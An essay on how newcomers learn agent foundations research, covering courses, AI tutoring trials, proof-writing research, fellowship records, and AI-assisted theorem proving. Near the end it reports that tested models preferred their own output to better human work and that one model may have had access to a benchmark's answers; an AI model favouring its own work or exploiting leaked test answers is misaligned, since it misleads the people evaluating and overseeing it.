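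The lecturer was Gergely Szucs, a mathematician who had worked with Vanessa Kosoy for two years. Kosoy has since published recordings of lectures on statistical learning theory that Szucs organised with Alex Flint, along with notes, homework and recordings of the homework discussions. She intends them for people who need to catch up before working on her agenda. A person studying alone can use these materials at any time, but has no refund to motivate them and nobody to mark their homework.

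Intensive courses provide more company but much less time on each subject. The Iliad Intensive, for example, spends only one day on agent foundations itself. Most participants in April 2026 liked the course and would recommend it, although the organisers say the teaching was uneven and some participants doubted the choice of topics. The Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, is slower, and its suggested reading includes Iliad's curriculum. It spends one week on agency and decision theory, and a final project determines students' grades.

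The AFFINE seminar, which ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in a chateau in the Czech countryside, had the most unusual format. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* offered free accommodation and food, and mentors including Abram Demski and Elliott Thornley. People could also follow the talks online. According to AFFINE, there were talks and workshops on four days of each week, and participants ran their own sessions on two others. The thirty participants mainly taught one another. An app collected reading material and let people mark the topics they were willing to explain, so someone who wanted to learn about an alternative to expected utility, for example, could book a session with a person who knew it.

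On a scale of one to ten, participants gave an average of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The organisers plan another seminar in January, with fewer scheduled activities and more time at whiteboards.

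These ratings show that people enjoyed the month and made useful contacts. They are poor evidence of learning, because nobody tested the participants or compared them with similar people who didn't attend, and a month is too short to judge long-term effects. Students can also be wrong about which teaching works. In a 2019 study of introductory physics at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared lectures with active classes, where students worked on problems in groups. The students learned more in the active classes but thought they had learned less.

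AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) says research shows that peer instruction produces "dramatically better retention" than traditional formats, but cites no study. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that active learning improves test results. In 2014, Scott Freeman and colleagues combined 225 studies of university science and mathematics courses and found that active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations and reduced the average failure rate from 34% to 22%. But in those courses a teacher who knew the answers had usually chosen the problems, whereas AFFINE's participants chose what to explain to each other, and their seminar was about unsolved problems.

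### Learning from an AI tutor

An AI system can partly fill the role of the friend Soares lacked, since it will point out a misread "or" in seconds at any hour. It will also do the exercise for the learner, which is a problem if they needed the practice.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested both uses with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, in a trial published in 2025. During practice sessions, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version instructed to give hints prepared by teachers and withhold the answer. A third had only their notes and textbooks. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, and did not realise that they had learned less. Those who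 had used the tutoring version did about as well as the group with books, despite their much higher practice scores.

Other trials have been more encouraging. In 2023 Harsh Kumar and colleagues gave about 1,200 adults mathematics problems like those in American college entrance tests. People who read explanations from a language model learned more than people who saw only the correct answers, especially if they had tried the problems first. In a 2025 trial at five British secondary schools, Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to students, and human tutors checked them before sending. These students solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for students whose tutors wrote their own messages. The trial had only 165 students, so this difference could easily be partly luck.

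Most of these learners were school students, and the models they used are now old. GPT-4 got only about half of the Turkish practice problems right, while current models rarely fail a textbook exercise. Model mistakes should therefore do less harm now, but learners can avoid even graduate-level exercises by asking for the answer. The results suggest trying a proof first, asking the model only to find the mistake or give a hint, and then writing the proof again without help.

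### In order, or backwards from a paper?

A person can learn subjects in the order a university would teach them, or start with a paper they want to understand and look up whatever they don't know. Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach people to do alignment research, sees a danger in the first approach. He wrote in a comment on AFFINE's plans that learners often study mathematics as an escape, because linear algebra may be hard "but at least the path is clear". Mateusz Bagiński, one of AFFINE's organisers, replied that people who first learn what others have tried can avoid approaches that are known to fail. He agreed that sticking with a confusing problem is a separate skill, and did not expect most participants to acquire it.

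Starting with the paper has its own drawbacks, as Soares found with model theory. He came to think he should have read a logic textbook first. Turner similarly warns that someone who studies quantum mechanics without knowing linear algebra has to learn the mathematics, the physical laws and their connection to the real world all at once. Wentworth says that skipping prerequisites is often a good idea, but his advice is for people who find a normal course load easy.

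"Logical Induction" is a good test of looking up prerequisites while reading, because the paper looks difficult. A reader who starts with its central definition, which describes prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, has little to look up.

| Term | What to look up | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive process | How a program can list sentences one after another | How to encode proofs as numbers |
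| Worlds consistent with the theorems so far | Truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" | Models of first-order logic |
| Efficiently computable | Polynomial running time | NP-completeness |
| Trader | Continuous functions | Topology |
| Exploits | What it means for a set of numbers to have a lower bound but no upper bound | Measure theory |

The second row can be harder for someone who has studied logic in order. In a logic textbook, any structure that makes "every number has property F" true also makes "7 has property F" true. In the paper, a "world" only has to follow the rules for words such as "and" and "not", so it can make the first sentence true and the second false until the deductive process produces a theorem that rules this out.

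Proofs require a little more. Take the buy-low, sell-high argument that each price settles down. Suppose a price keeps falling below 30 cents and rising above 70. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so a trader can't switch from buying one share below 30 cents to buying none above it. The trader can instead buy a full share at 30 cents or less, nothing at 40 cents or more, and a proportion in between, such as half a share at 35 cents. Readers who looked up the definition of "continuous" will understand why the order has to shrink gradually.

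To turn the example into a general proof, the reader has to look up the *limit superior* and *limit inferior*, the highest and lowest levels a sequence keeps coming back to. If a price never settles, these differ. The reader also needs to know that there are fractions between any two different numbers, because the trader's program has to store its buying and selling thresholds exactly. When the existence proof uses Brouwer's theorem, a reader can take it on trust and just check that its conditions hold.

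A reader can fill most of these gaps by reading a few pages. Limits are the exception, so a reader who has never studied them will probably save time by working through the opening chapters of an analysis textbook in order before returning to the paper.

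## Which gaps most often stop newcomers?

A brief search finds no survey that asks newcomers to agent foundations what stopped them. Newcomers also notice some gaps more easily than others. For example, a reader who has never studied limits notices the gap as soon as a proof uses one. The closest surveys cover AI safety as a whole. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes one run in early 2021 by AI Safety Support, an organisation for people entering the field. Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people from industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers researchers' backgrounds, personalities and opinions.

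The evidence about which gaps stop newcomers to agent foundations is indirect. The table ranks five gaps by the strength of that evidence, so the order may not match how common they are.

| Gap | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Criticism, company and money | Programme records, organisers' opinions | Organisers who need money have a reason to stress the shortage |
| 2. Knowing the field's literature | Records of two groups of newcomers | Both groups had the same leader, and the gap delayed them without stopping them |
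| 3. Writing proofs | Education research | The students were undergraduates on ordinary courses |
| 4. Choosing a tractable problem | Mentors' opinions | Nobody counted cases |
| 5. Turning an idea into a definition | One trainer's observation, one study of students | There is very little of it |

### The first Dovetail fellowship

The fullest record comes from the first Dovetail fellowship, which Altair advertised in September 2024 at $25 an hour. Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow joined from a team Altair had led at AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into project teams. Altair rejected some applicants because they were clearly not interested in agent foundations or had research interests too far from Altair's. Others were too weak in mathematics, or too advanced in mathematics or career stage for Altair to help. Altair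 did not say how many people were rejected for each reason, including weak mathematics.

By mid-February 2025, Altair had paid the fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work, or about 240 hours each. They had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, two opinion pieces and no papers. They had spent most of the first three months learning the field's ideas, as the camp team had. Altair concluded that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed, and extended the fellowship by four months.

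Some of the delay came from how Altair ran the group. Altair let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, and they chose four different ones, so they had less reason to work together and Altair found it hard to follow all four. Altair later wished the fellows had presented their projects to each other after a few weeks.

Dovetail's 2026 call for fellows gives an estimate of six weeks instead of three months. Altair had also estimated six weeks when advertising the first fellowship, so the estimate seems to have risen with experience and then fallen back. The two figures may be compatible, because the 2026 estimate is for learning enough concepts to see how they relate to the research problems, which is less than being ready to solve one. The 2026 fellows could also work full-time. Six full-time weeks are 240 hours, about the total each of the first fellows worked. A half-time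 fellow would have worked only 120 hours after six weeks, with four weeks of the fellowship left.

The first fellowship continued despite the fellows' slow learning because Altair still had more than half of a $60,000 grant. Without that money, the fellows would have had to leave around the time they became useful.

### Reports from other programmes

AI Safety Camp is shorter still. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on interviews with participants and mentors, puts a team's project at about a hundred hours. In agent foundations, the project would probably end before the team had learned the prerequisites. The camp may be more useful for recruitment. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin concluded that the camp's largest contribution is bringing in researchers who would otherwise not have joined the field. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and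 Yagudin is a former participant. Alfred Harwood's case supports the conclusion. According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, he had a doctorate in physics and became interested in agent foundations after taking part in the camp in January 2024. He now helps lead Dovetail's fellowship.

AI Safety Camp (2025) lists the outputs of its tenth round, including published papers, grants for further research and moves to full-time work, so it leaves out the people who got stuck.

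Comparable reports are hard to find for PIBBSS and for MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Two AFFINE mentors who know the programmes commented on AFFINE's appeal for funding. Lucius Bushnaq wrote that recent MATS graduates often seem not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Kaarel Hänni thought most programmes did little to develop original thinkers, but made an exception for PIBBSS. Both were recommending that donors fund an alternative, so their comments are better evidence of what experienced theorists worry about than of what happens to participants.

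### Criticism, company and money

A lack of money can stop newcomers who have every other qualification. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) describes a plan to pay two to four people for three months of research that summer, with weekly calls and a two-week workshop. Kosoy then cancelled the programme because she had no funding.

Interest had been modest anyway. Applicants needed to have proved original theorems and to take a mathematics test. When Kosoy asked in a comment what had held people back, one person replied that they had wanted to try a course in learning theory before deciding. Another reader wanted to see the projects before spending time on an application, and Kosoy added nine examples. The shortage of money therefore affected few people, most of whom had probably already filled the other gaps.

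A shortage of mentors may affect many more newcomers. In the dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, Matt MacDermott describes a large pool of junior people who have read plenty about alignment but have no mentor. He also sees many experienced scientists in relevant subjects who know nothing about alignment. He suggests sending the junior people to work as research assistants for these scientists, so that each could teach the other.

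Mentors matter more here than in most subjects because researchers get so little other feedback. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, wrote in support of AFFINE that learning to approach the central problems probably takes several years, with feedback that is "sparse but non-zero". A bad definition of agency can look reasonable until someone thinks of the right counterexample, and someone working alone has to think of every counterexample themselves. Benson-Tilsen thinks newcomers should learn to expect that a plausible hypothesis is wrong and to look for its flaws immediately, because few people do this by default.

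### Finding out what is already known

Gietelink Oldenziel thinks young people entering alignment put much of their energy and talent into "reinventing the wheel". The way the field publishes makes this likely. Soares warned that posts on MIRI's research forum "can be quite opaque", because they were meant for discussing unfinished results among researchers who already understood each other. Altair thinks most research is poorly explained, since the ability to get results has little to do with the ability to communicate them. *Problems of people new to AI safety and my project ideas*, which is based on interviews, says that AI safety as a whole has many narrow subfields that are hard for a newcomer to navigate.

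Even people who teach the subject can miss an important essay. For example, Iliad's 2026 course materials repeated the claim about expected utility that Thornley had disputed three years earlier. A textbook would have put the claim and the objection in the same chapter.

Mathematical ability doesn't fill this gap. MacDermott gives the example of a busy scientist who enters the field without knowing that the signal used to train an AI system may differ from the goal the system ends up with. The scientist could build a research programme on that mistake, while a junior person who had read a lot of essays would notice it immediately. This may be why the gap is so clear at Dovetail, even though Altair had turned down applicants whose mathematics was too weak.

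### Starting a proof

There is a research literature on learning to write proofs. For *Making the Transition to Formal Proof* (1994), Moore observed a University of Georgia course meant to teach 16 students to read and write proofs. He attended every class, interviewed the professor, and worked closely with five of the students. They had the most trouble understanding the concepts, using mathematical language, and getting started.

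The final exam included a short problem about one-to-one functions. A function is one-to-one if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The students had to prove that if *f*∘*g*, the function that applies *g* and then *f*, is one-to-one, then *g* is too. All but one began by writing down that *f*∘*g* is one-to-one, since that was the information they had. A proof that works begins with the definition of what they had to show:

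1. Suppose g(x) = g(y).
2. Then f(g(x)) = f(g(y)).
3. Since *f*∘*g* is one-to-one, x = y.

In a proof that a function is one-to-one, the definition of "one-to-one" supplies both the first line and the conclusion, and the given information is only needed at the end. One final-year student, whom Moore calls Linda, knew a definition of "one-to-one" and could give examples of functions that were and weren't. But she could not say how to prove that a function was one-to-one, even after Moore explained an equivalent definition that sets out the steps. Students who could not start a proof could often finish it once he helped them begin.

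Moore could not tell whether the students who failed the exam question had misunderstood "one-to-one" or had been distracted by the information about *f*∘*g*. Keith Weber separated knowledge from strategy more clearly in two studies, which he summarises in *What is proof and what is its role in mathematics?*, a review for the Mathematical Association of America. Eight undergraduates who had finished a course in abstract algebra tried to prove statements about groups. Weber counted only the cases in which a student knew the necessary facts and could write the proof when told which ones to use. Without that hint, the students failed in 68% of these cases. They often looked for any theorem with the right conclusion and tried to prove its assumptions, even when these were unlikely to be true.

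Someone who learns from books may find this particularly hard, because a printed proof doesn't show how its author found it. Blum-Smith, writing on an American Mathematical Society (AMS) blog, adds that people pick up some proof skills from mathematical culture. Instructors who learned them this way may not realise there is anything to teach.

There is more evidence about the difficulty than about how to overcome it. *Efficiency of Learning from Proof Blocks Versus Writing Proofs* (2022) describes its experiment as the first, to its authors' knowledge, on improving students' ability to write proofs rather than understand them. In an older comparison in Weber's review, covering ten years, students whose introductory course drilled one proof technique at a time were two to three times as likely to pass real analysis as students who had ordinary lectures. But the comparison wasn't randomized,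 and the teacher who designed the course also made the comparison.

Gamage (2026), in *Scaffold-Write-Debug*, describes a method that a person studying alone could copy. Her 25 real analysis students first filled in the missing steps of a proof, then wrote a similar one unaided, and finally corrected a faulty one. One faulty proof was meant to show that *x*² approaches 4 as *x* approaches 2. Such a proof must give, for any allowed error ε, a distance δ such that *x*² is within ε of 4 whenever *x* is within δ of 2. The faulty proof used δ = ε/|x + 2|, which makes the algebra work but depends on *x*, although δ must be fixed before *x* is chosen. We can repair it by keeping *x* within 1 of 2, so that |x + 2| is less than 5, and letting δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/5.

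Students told Gamage that the method gave them somewhere to start, and she saw their proofs become clearer over the term. She doesn't claim that the method caused the improvement, because the students also had lectures, homework and feedback.

People can also start proofs in different ways. Alcock and Weber (2005) interviewed eleven students and looked closely at two, one who worked from examples and one who worked from the wording of the definitions. Both had some success, so a learner who is stuck with one approach can try the other. Proof assistants, programs that check proofs, can provide the feedback that a solitary learner lacks. However, *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (2026) warns that skills learned with them don't necessarily carry over to pen-and-paper proofs.

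All this research concerns textbook theorems, which students know to be true. Researchers in agent foundations don't know in advance whether a statement is true or which facts will help prove it, so choosing a strategy is probably even harder for them. Yet few people in the fellowships are probably stuck on elementary proofs, because organisers select applicants who can already write them. This gap probably stops people before they apply or when they are turned down.

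### Definitions and problems

Even a precise sentence can be hard to formalise. Weber's review describes a study by Annie and John Selden, who asked 61 students in introductory proof courses to translate informal mathematical statements into logical notation. The students succeeded less than 10% of the time. One statement was that a function is increasing on an interval if, for any two numbers in the interval, the larger has the larger output. None of the 20 students who tried to translate it succeeded.

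A newcomer to agent foundations often starts with a vague claim, such as "a successful agent must have a model of its world". Many of Wentworth's trainees in 2022 had a related difficulty: they produced a definition but did not claim that anything followed from it. Weber notes that a proof can justify a definition by showing that the properties people expect of the concept follow from it. A definition hasn't been justified in this way if nothing has been shown to follow from it. It is hard to say how many people stop because they can't yet define their terms, since they have little to publish and others may not find out that they tried.

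Organisers also seem to expect newcomers to have trouble choosing a problem. Kosoy's participants would have had to choose from her list, and Dovetail's 2026 call includes one-page descriptions of possible projects. Johannes Mayer found that the people he taught often got distracted by a problem that was appealing and tractable but didn't matter. Ammann has seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without any idea of how the answers would bear on AI risk.

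A ready-made list of problems spares fellows from having to find one during the fellowship, but they then have to choose their next problem alone. Dovetail instead develops a proposal with each applicant, which gives them more practice in choosing. This takes more of the organisers' time, and after the first fellowship Altair thought that some fellows would have been just as happy with projects that let them work together.

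### Preparing too long, publishing too soon

Someone who has noticed a gap can also spend too long trying to fill it. Soares told readers of his guide not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away". He advised them to skip what they know, replace or drop textbooks they dislike, and change topics if one doesn't interest them. Study can also become the kind of escape Mayer warned about, which is hard to detect from outside because reading a useful book looks the same as reading to avoid a problem.

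A commenter on *Getting started independently in AI Safety* points out that many newcomers have the opposite problem. They don't feel held back enough, and would have benefited from a course before attempting a project. The commenter asks how anyone can tell which group they belong to. One way is to try a problem and see whether failure reveals a specific gap. If someone finds that they need martingales, for example, it makes sense to read about them. Another book is unlikely to help someone who has already finished three without attempting a problem.

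AFFINE's organisers saw a different distraction at their 2026 seminar. Participants kept trying to produce something they could show, although they were free to spend the month thinking. About halfway through, according to one participant, the organisers held a compulsory meeting to tell everyone to stop. The organisers say that plainly explaining the seminar's purpose worked better than trying to design incentives. They blame this habit on the wider field, where funders reward visible results and most programmes expect them within months.

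Benson-Tilsen had foreseen something like this when AFFINE announced that participants would present what they learned. He suggested giving full credit for a talk explaining why the speaker was still dissatisfied with the obvious answers to one basic question. Such a talk would also let the audience criticise thinking that would otherwise stay private.

Endless study and hurried publication are both attractive because a finished chapter or a published post clearly shows progress, whereas a month spent on a confused question may leave nothing to show. But Altair's fellows had good reasons to write explanations of existing work, and Altair thought the time well spent. Pursuing visible output does harm mainly when people choose their questions on that basis.

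### Telling the gaps apart

Most of these gaps feel the same to a learner, as weeks without progress. The following tasks might help identify which gap is responsible, though nobody has tested them for this purpose. Each should take between an afternoon and a week.

| Likely gap | Sign | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | You can follow a printed proof but can't begin one | Prove that if *f*∘*g* is onto, then *f* is onto |
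| Forming a definition | You can give examples of an idea, but nothing could show that you are wrong about it | Define "this agent is at least as powerful as that one", find an awkward case, and prove one consequence |
| Knowing the literature | Your ideas keep turning out to be old | Take a claim from an essay and find the best published objection to it |
| Choosing a problem | You can't say what a partial answer would look like | Write half a page on the smallest interesting case and what its solution would change |
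| Criticism, company and money | Your work improves once someone reads it, or stops when you run out of free time | Send two pages to one reader with a specific question, and count your free hours in a normal week |
| Endless preparation | You know which book comes next but not what it is for | Put the books away for a week, attempt a problem, and list what you lacked |

A function is onto if every member of the set it maps into is the output of some input. The proof in the first task should start with any member *z* of the set *f* maps into. Since *f*∘*g* is onto, some *x* has f(g(x)) = z, so *f* sends g(x) to *z*. Someone who can finish after seeing only the proof's first sentence should practise beginnings, for example by covering up printed proofs and writing just their first and last lines. Someone who still can't finish probably needs to go back to the definitions.

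For the second task, a learner could borrow an idea from Cartesian frames and define one agent as at least as powerful as another if it can ensure every fact the other can. Suppose one agent can only decide whether to carry an umbrella, and another can only decide whether to wear a hat. Under this definition, neither is at least as powerful as the other, which some people will accept and others will take as a reason to change the definition. The definition also implies that if A is at least as powerful as B, and B is at least as powerful as C, then A is at least as powerful as C. A learner who writes a good definition but can't think of anything to prove from it has the same difficulty as Wentworth's trainees.

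In the literature task, someone who picks the claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility should find Thornley's essay. If they find only essays that repeat the claim, they would do better to ask an experienced reader than to keep searching.

A lack of free time can discourage newcomers. The first Dovetail fellows averaged 240 hours each and spent most of their early hours catching up. Someone with five free hours a week would need 48 weeks to put in as much time. That person may have no gap in ability, and could gain more from a part-time grant than from another textbook.

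## What must a person still know when AI can prove theorems?

If newcomers often get stuck on proofs, AI that can prove theorems could remove one obstacle. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the hypothesis is the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

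The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, confirmed the proof within a day. Understanding it will take longer, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge himself does not yet follow all the proof's arguments.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting in the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude chose a surprising length for a long chain of constructions, a choice central to the argument, so it did more than fill in routine steps.

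AI's abilities are uneven even where a computer can check the answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematics index of Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress. On Epoch AI's software index, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

There is much less evidence about AI in agent foundations. In one clear case, GPT-6 Astra found a better regret bound for Kosoy and Pathak's robust bandits. Over a million rounds, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But Kosoy and Pathak had already defined the problem, decided what to compare the learner with, and found an algorithm whose bound the model could try to improve.

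Abram Demski says Claude 4.8 is "over some sort of tipping point for me", and that he now feels he can "just keep going and keep making progress". AFFINE's organisers, who quote him, think Claude Fable is much better still at technical mathematics. Both are impressions given without worked examples, and both predate the autumn's results.

### The argument that framing is the scarce skill

The organisers think this changes what newcomers should practise. Their argument has five steps:

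1. Models are improving fastest on well-specified problems with a clear test of success, such as coding and technical mathematics, because developers can easily reward good answers there.
2. Models will therefore keep getting better at research within an agreed framework faster than at finding a framework.
3. If nothing changes, people will hand the problem of aligning superintelligence to weaker AI systems.
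4. Even if those systems are trustworthy, people will struggle to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves, and the systems will be weakest where no framework exists.
5. Progress will then depend on people who understand the problem, and the decisive skill will be finding the right questions and making them clear to others.

The Riemann proof fits the first step well, since mathematicians had agreed on the question for 167 years. Agent foundations has few questions with that kind of agreement.

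The second step is a forecast, and the same proof gives some reason to doubt it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao expected any solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, AI has already helped with a kind of framing, though the question itself was fixed. The article also raises the opposite possibility, that this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The organisers also have an interest in the conclusion, because they run a seminar that trains people in framing.

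Their fourth step is also a reason to learn mathematics, because someone who can't do it will find it hard to judge a model's mathematical work. Lean can check the proof, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem is the one they needed.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Before the checkers had finished with Alpöge's files, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that he also warned that they had to establish that it proved the intended hypothesis. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers can't yet check a theorem about agent safety in the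 same way, because no library contains an agreed statement of "this agent is safe".

A small technical convention can be enough to spoil a statement. Mathlib defines any number divided by zero as zero, which makes division easier to work with. Suppose a researcher uses it to define the value of an act as the agent's average payoff given that act:

value(act) = Σ P(S and act) × payoff / P(act)

Suppose the agent that must choose between $5 and $10 is certain that it will take the $5. It gives taking the $10 probability zero, so the value of taking the $10 is 0/0, which Lean defines as 0. The value of taking the $5 is 5, so Lean will accept a proof that the agent takes the act with the highest value. Every step of the proof is correct, even though the agent takes the smaller amount. To catch the fault, the researcher has to know that conditional probability involves division and ask what happens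 when the divisor is zero.

An assumption can also be easy to miss because it is contained in a single symbol. In 2010 Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published a regret bound for Markov decision processes that grows in proportion to D, the average time an agent taking the best route needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the environment contains a trap the agent cannot leave, D is infinite and the bound allows any amount of regret. An AI system could improve the rest of the formula many times without producing a guarantee for an agent that might do irreversible damage, such as blowing up its laboratory.

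### When a rock is an agent

A researcher who wants theorems about agents might begin with the idea that an agent always does what is best by its own standard. To make this precise, let π(o) be the action a system takes after observation *o*. The system is an agent if there is a utility function *u* such that, for every observation *o* and every available action *a*,

u(o, π(o)) ≥ u(o, a)

Lean would accept this definition, but it classifies a rock on a hillside as an agent. The rock's observations are dry weather and storms, its available actions are staying and rolling, and it always stays. If *u* is 1 for staying and 0 for rolling, whatever the weather, the inequality holds in every case.

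The same method works for any system, including Shah's twitching robot. A theorem about all agents in this sense is therefore a theorem about all systems, and we learn nothing about an AI system by proving that it is an agent. This is because the words "there is a utility function" let us choose the function after seeing the behaviour.

One repair is to make utility depend only on where things end up. The rock can end up on the hillside or in the valley. We should also require these two outcomes to have different utilities, since otherwise every action would be equally good. The rock still passes, because we can say that it prefers the hillside.

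Suppose a second rock stays put in dry weather but rolls down in a storm. Staying put requires the hillside to be at least as good as the valley, and rolling down requires the reverse, so the two utilities would have to be equal. The new definition forbids this, so it excludes the second rock but still includes the first, which never moves.

Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes both rocks, but also a fixed chess program.

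If someone asked a current model for a trivial case, it would probably find the first rock at once. Models may therefore make good Breakers in Demski's game, although this is a guess. Someone still has to think of asking, and then decide, based on what the definition is for, whether the rock is a reason to give up the definition or an acceptable lowest case. Reading this definition correctly took attention to the order of "there is" and "for every" rather than advanced mathematics. People usually learn to pay that attention by writing proofs.

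### Evidence on who does what

Epoch AI gave six models tasks drawn from its everyday work and graded the results by hand (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's overall index of benchmarks.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is risky to let a model choose between its own definition and a person's. They did better on some other tasks, and two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level.

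These results only indirectly support the claim that judgement lags behind technical ability. Epoch studies trends in AI, so the results don't measure how well models find definitions in mathematics or philosophy.

Users report a similar contrast. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. As counterevidence, he notes that the same model leads TasteVal, a benchmark meant to measure taste in choosing experiments. He adds that TasteVal may really test experimental design, and that the model may have had some access to the answers.

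The organisers of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, have had to decide what they still want from human authors. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why people study them. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and the public list showed 1,665 in November.

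Under the new rules, each person may be an author of at most five papers. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use, and every listed author must be human. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should cover the context of the problem, why the results are interesting, the main ideas of the proofs and the main technical difficulties. A reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

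The committee calls these policies experiments. They show what one group of experts values but don't prove that authors who understand their papers later do better research. Still, the talk has to cover both the importance of the problem and the ideas in the proof, so an author who had learned only how to frame problems, or only proof techniques, would do badly.

Programmes that train people for alignment research haven't dropped mathematics either. Iliad still uses mathematical strength to select people for its autumn 2026 courses and fellowship. The Fields Academy course has no formal prerequisites, but it draws on probability, learning theory, game theory and logic, and students should aim for a project that contributes something new. Both organisations made their plans before the Riemann proof, so the plans are weak evidence about what they would ask for now.

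### What changes in each subject

The table applies the argument to each subject. For the mathematical subjects, the "loses value" column has the most support, because models already do this kind of work. The "keeps value" column follows from the need to check what a theorem is about. The last column is conjecture, since it assumes that models will remain worse at framing than at proof. The whole philosophy row is also conjecture, because the autumn's results were all in mathematics.

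| Subject | Loses value | Keeps value | May gain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and measure theory | Working through inequalities between entropies | Noticing a condition with probability zero, or a truth outside the prior | Choosing which variables a model of the world should contain |
| Learning theory | Tightening a known regret bound | Finding the assumption that rules out traps | Choosing what to compare a learner with |
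| Logic and computability | Writing out derivations in Peano arithmetic | Distinguishing "provable" from "true" | Deciding what an agent could rely on instead of proof |
| Fixed points and category theory | Checking that a theorem's conditions hold | Knowing that a fixed point may exist without being unique | Deciding which features of an agent a change of description should preserve |
| Decision theory and game theory | Calculating equilibria and expected utilities | Seeing which axiom a conclusion depends on, such as completeness | Saying what "if I took the $10" should mean |
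| Philosophy of mind and of action | Collecting published counterexamples | Judging whether a counterexample matters | Stating what a definition of agency is for |

Routine derivation may still be worth doing as practice, even when nobody needs the result. Someone who knows a definition but can't use it in a proof, like Linda in Moore's study, might read the definition of an agent, think of several good examples, and never notice that the rock also satisfies it. It is an open question whether people can learn to notice such things without first writing many proofs. In the Turkish school trial, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it. This is a reason for caution, but those students were learning school mathematics and weren't asked to judge definitions.
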